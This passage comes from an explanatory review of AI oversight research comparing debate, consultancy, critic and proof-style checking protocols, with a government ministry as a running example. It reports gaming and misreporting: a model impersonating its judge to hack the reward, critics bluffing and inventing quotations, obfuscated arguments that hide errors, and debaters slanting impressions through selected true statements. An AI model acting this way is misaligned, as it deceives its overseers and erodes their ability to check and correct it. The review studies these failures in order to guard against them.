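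The main result for debate comes from 92 people who chose between two statements. Their improvement after reading a debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028, after correction for multiple tests). But their final accuracy was 57.6%, with a margin of error of about ten points, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that they did better than the 50% expected from guessing. They began below 50%, so tossing a coin after the debate would have raised their expected accuracy by almost nine points.

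How people changed their answers is better evidence that the debates were informative. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 (35%) switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who started with the right answer (11%) switched to the wrong one. In the consultancy experiment, 16 of the 39 who started with the wrong answer (41%) switched to the right one, and 18 of the 41 who started with the right answer (44%) switched to the wrong one. So people who read a debate were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, while those who questioned a consultant changed both about equally often.

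Consultancy also raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73%, while their accuracy fell slightly. If those ratings are read as probabilities, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 6 points to 25. With debate, confidence rose from 58% to 68%, less than accuracy did, so the gap shrank from about 17 points to 10. An organization that picked the protocol that left its overseers most confident would therefore pick consultancy.

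The comparison between the two protocols is less certain than the separate results suggest. People in the consultancy experiment happened to start with accuracy ten points higher, so they had less room to improve. The difference in final accuracy was about 9 points, with a margin of error of about 15.

Carro and colleagues also balanced participants' starting beliefs. Before the specific question, participants chose which of two general statements they believed, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The researchers randomly dropped responses where necessary so that about half the sample held the false belief. In the main debate experiment, people with the false belief went from 20.0% accuracy to 44.4%, still less than half, and those with the true belief went from 61.7% to 70.2%. A sample with more misinformed people would therefore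 have shown a larger average gain, though neither group's change was significant on its own.

### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues took 216 people who had read debates in three of the experiments, sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three who had seen the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. The weighted vote, which gave more influence to confident members, was right in 47 groups and the simple majority in 45. That difference is too small to show that weighting helps.

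Some improvement from voting follows from arithmetic. If each of three people is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right is:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

With *p* at 0.576, the majority is right 61% of the time, close to what the researchers found. With *p* at 0.45, it is right about 43% of the time, so voting lowers accuracy when most people would choose the wrong answer. Groups in which most members held the false general belief still voted correctly less than half the time after a debate, at 42% with simple majorities and 44% with weighting. Adding more analysts wouldn't help the ministry either if they all overlook how the districts joined the pilot.

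Group discussion did no better. After people read a debate and talked it over in small groups, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their confidence rose from 66% to 71%. If the ministry asks several people to judge a debate, it should collect their votes before they talk.

### When the judge is an AI

Developers would like AI models to do the judging, because training requires far more verdicts than people can give. Carro and colleagues found that debate didn't reliably make AI judges more accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

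Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 was right more often after the debate than people were. The AI judges had probably learned many of the facts in training, so they had less to gain from the debate. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate then made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly more accurate when the belief was true and less accurate when it was false. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. The researchers also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason, so some of the results may reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

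Larger panels of AI judges were no more accurate. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but these judges also had different personas, so the gain may have come from the personas rather than the mix of models. The results still give the ministry another reason not to treat agreement between copies of one assistant as independent confirmation.

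### Whether debate exposes bad reasoning or supplies missing facts

A debate can give someone a fact she lacks without making her better at judging arguments. One debate that Carro and colleagues used was about whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded research and decided that they weren't viable. The debater for the true statement pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. Anyone who had forgotten Concorde could correct their answer without finding a flaw in the other side's logic. The researchers acknowledge that their questions are hard because the content is unfamiliar, not because they require many steps of reasoning.

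The earlier successes have a similar explanation. Michael and colleagues hid the passage from the judge but let the debaters quote from it, and so did Khan and colleagues. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the passage. In 2024, a team at Google DeepMind found that when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge to answer directly.

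Elasky and colleagues designed a better test, in which the judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. A weaker AI judged a stronger one's answers to programming tasks and visual logic puzzles. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which combines how well a judge identifies right answers and wrong ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Adding a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

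This is evidence that criticism can expose bad reasoning when no facts are missing. For it to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, judges checked the answer much less often once a critic had commented on it. They treated the critic's disagreement as testimony, so they were again deciding which source seemed competent.

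Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. An organization that only wants to check answers may therefore need one good objection rather than a full debate. Elasky and colleagues say five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. In a companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they add mathematics problems and report that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain ability level.

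All the judges in these experiments were AI models, and a program could check every answer. None of the experiments shows that debate helps people who already have all the facts find a flaw in a causal argument like the one about reminders.

### Training on the outcome of a debate

Debate was originally meant to improve training, where rewarding a model for approval can teach it to write convincing errors. An earlier attempt to train debaters did not make judges significantly more accurate, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early success.

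In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate also protects a weak judge from a model that is learning to fool it. They trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems and used a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge saw only the solution in the baseline. In the debate version, the model being trained played both solver and critic. If six of the judge's eight votes favored the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

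In the baseline, the solver learned to impersonate the judge or a critic in its own text, and was doing so in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the solver's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With a critic, these tricks didn't become dominant, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when a program checked the answers. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference:

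$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

Avoiding the later decline matters more than the small gain of two points, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

By the end of training, the critic also rarely conceded that a solution was correct, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because winning brought more reward. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and think that without a restriction of this kind, training on debate would by default teach the critic to fool the judge. The limit also prevents the critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

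When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, the critic often bluffed, sometimes inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training even though they added nothing when Elasky and colleagues tested models without training them. The ministry could protect its analyst from invented quotations by using software to check each one against the original, as DeepMind's fact-checking display did.

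### Asking the AIs to resolve their disagreement

Debaters have a reason to persuade, so some researchers would rather have the AIs cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two AIs that have given different answers look for the crux, the premise or inference their disagreement depends on. In each round, either AI may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of rounds, and a weaker judge then reads the exchange and decides.

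On expert-level exam questions, the judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol and 49.2% with debate. The protocol is designed for cases where the AIs disagree and one of them is right, so picking one of their two answers at random would be right half the time, about as often as these judges were with debate.

Much of the gain could come from the AIs correcting each other, with the judge approving whatever they agree on. This makes her job easier but gives her little protection if they agree on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the AIs are broadly honest and follow their instructions. The protocol may suit a ministry with two competent assistants that sometimes disagree. It wouldn't help with the argument about reminders if neither assistant noticed that the districts had volunteered, because there would be no disagreement to resolve.

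### How many checks are enough

Zhang and colleagues treat a conversation with an AI as an interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. The overseer chooses part of the AI's claim to check, and the AI supplies the details. She rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed. Asking the AI to clarify doesn't count as a check, because a false claim could easily pass.

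Each check has two error rates. A false claim may pass even if the overseer carries out the check properly, with probability *a*, and she may carry it out wrongly, with probability *e*. In a simplified version of the model, where the AI always supplies adequate details and a claim has to pass *n* checks:

$$P(\text{accept a false claim}) \le (a+e)^n \qquad P(\text{accept a true claim}) \ge (1-e)^n$$

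These bounds hold only if neither error rate rises during the conversation. If *a* is 50% and *e* is 5%, five checks let through at most about 5% of false claims and accept at least 77% of true ones. Ten checks let through at most about 0.3% of false claims, but may accept only 60% of true ones. More checking can therefore lead the overseer to reject more true claims even when she has plenty of time, and if she gets tired, *e* will rise.

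The difficulty is finding a trustworthy value for *a*. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule. If the schedule violates one of its 100 requirements, checking one at random finds the violation only 1% of the time, so *a* is 99%. The organizer would have to check 95 requirements to have a 95% chance of finding it. Random checks work much better if a false claim violates many requirements.

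Nobody knows how often a false conclusion would get past a reminder question such as "Were the districts comparable?" The ministry could estimate this by planting flaws, but the estimate might not hold for an AI that gives cleverer answers than the one tested. The paper's simulations had one AI question another and included no people, so they don't measure how often people make mistakes when checking.

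### Long arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Debate has a similar problem with long arguments. In the dispute over 1,024 figures, the second debater has to know which half of the list is wrong. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this by making what they call an obfuscated argument, which both sides know contains an error that neither can find.

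They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two very large primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, because it has none below some number X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but an honest debater could reliably say which one only if they knew how to factor the number. Otherwise, the honest debater can only say that there must be an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a long and correct proof.

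Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than finding its factors. But people who debated physics questions in their experiments used the same tactic, and the researchers could construct such arguments for every physics question they studied. The arguments had many plausible steps, almost all correct, so a judge who checked a few would usually find nothing wrong. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that in ordinary debate, a debater who can't identify a flaw loses, so a dishonest opponent can use an obfuscated argument to force a draw.

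One reply, suggested by Barnes and Christiano, is to trust an argument only if it is either short enough for debaters to find a single flaw or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws. A case for reminders that cited six separate trials could survive an error in one of them, but a chain of 20 inferences, each depending on the one before, could not survive an error in any of its steps.

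Another option is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. This removes the problem but loses the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge has to examine only a small part of the argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol that changes who has to find the error. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low. If neither AI can locate a flaw, the estimator wins, so hiding an error no longer helps the prover. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average without much more computing power.

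The protocol achieves this by rejecting some correct arguments. Suppose an argument has 20 independent steps that must all be true. If each step has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has an 82% chance, but that falls to 36% if each step has a 95% chance. An estimator could defeat the argument by being slightly more doubtful about every step, and the prover would have trouble showing that any one estimate was unreasonable. An honest prover can therefore be sure of winning only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small changes.

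An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the researchers corrected by changing how they define stability. There is also little practical evidence that AIs will learn to play this way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained a model to use the protocol and found that it exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behavior. They argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure, but their model had one billion parameters, far fewer than frontier systems have, so their result is weak evidence about those systems. Shah and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments as an active research problem.

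### True statements that still mislead

Every figure in the argument about reminders is accurate, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Barnes and Christiano met the same problem in debates where the judge examined one claim at a time, because the honest debater could find no false claim to challenge. Their solution was to let debaters also dispute whether the claims together support the answer. Any protocol the ministry adopts needs a similar rule, or the analyst could verify all the pilot's figures and still approve the recommendation.

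They also introduced cross-examination to deal with ambiguous statements. When a debater makes a claim, the system saves a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so it can't change the meaning of its claim to fit later arguments.

Even a debate that reaches the right verdict can leave a false impression about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a debater can usually win with several sets of true statements, and can choose among them for another purpose. For instance, an AI that correctly argues for mobile clinics could take all its examples from one supplier and leave the analyst with a favorable view of that company. In a mathematical model of debate, the researchers prove that a debater can convey more and more information about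 an unrelated question as the rounds go on without hurting its chance of winning. They didn't measure whether this changes what people believe.

Debate has further problems on questions without an answer key. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion before an AI judge. They were more persuasive when arguing for the position they had favored beforehand. But another AI that compared individual arguments gave higher ratings to those that went against the model's own position, especially for clarity and relevance. An overseer who rewards the clearer argument might therefore reward one that the debater doesn't accept. Debaters who spoke second also had a significant advantage, so both sides should submit their arguments at the same time.

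### Choosing a protocol

The right protocol depends on what the overseer lacks. The suggestions below go beyond what experiments with human overseers have shown, so the last column gives something to test before relying on each one.

| What the overseer lacks | Protocol to try | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check an answer that she could judge herself | One AI critic, whose objections she verifies | Whether the critic finds more planted flaws than she does, and how many it invents |
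| Facts that the AIs can supply | Debate with checked quotations, and independent votes if several overseers are available | Whether the quotations alone help as much |
| The ability to find a flaw that she would understand if someone pointed it out | A critic or debate that narrows the dispute to one step | Whether she catches more flaws when she already has all the facts |
| A way to choose between two honest AIs that disagree | Joint resolution of the disagreement | How often the AIs agree on a wrong answer |
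| The ability to check a long argument all at once | Stepwise checking, plus a check that the steps support the conclusion | Both error rates for each kind of check |
| Any way to confirm an objection, even with help | An expert, or a shorter or more robust argument | Whether the critic itself can find flaws in arguments of this length |

When a choice has no known correct answer, such as the choice between reminders and mobile clinics, a debate can bring up considerations that the analyst has missed. The ministry shouldn't treat the winner as the correct answer, because nobody has shown that the better option tends to win.

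The ministry can test any of these protocols by sandwiching. Suppose its analysts get 60% of reasoning questions right alone, epidemiologists get 90%, and analysts who see a critic's objections get 72%. The objections then close 40% of the gap between the analysts and the epidemiologists. But if the assistant alone gets 70% right, analysts who accepted all its answers would do almost as well as those who saw the objections.

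The ministry could test whether the critic improves analysts' reasoning or only supplies facts. Every analyst would get the argument and the full pilot report. One group would get nothing else, a second would also see the passages the critic cites, and a third would see those passages with the critic's objections. If the second group did as well as the third, the ministry could show staff the passage on how districts joined the pilot and leave out the objections.
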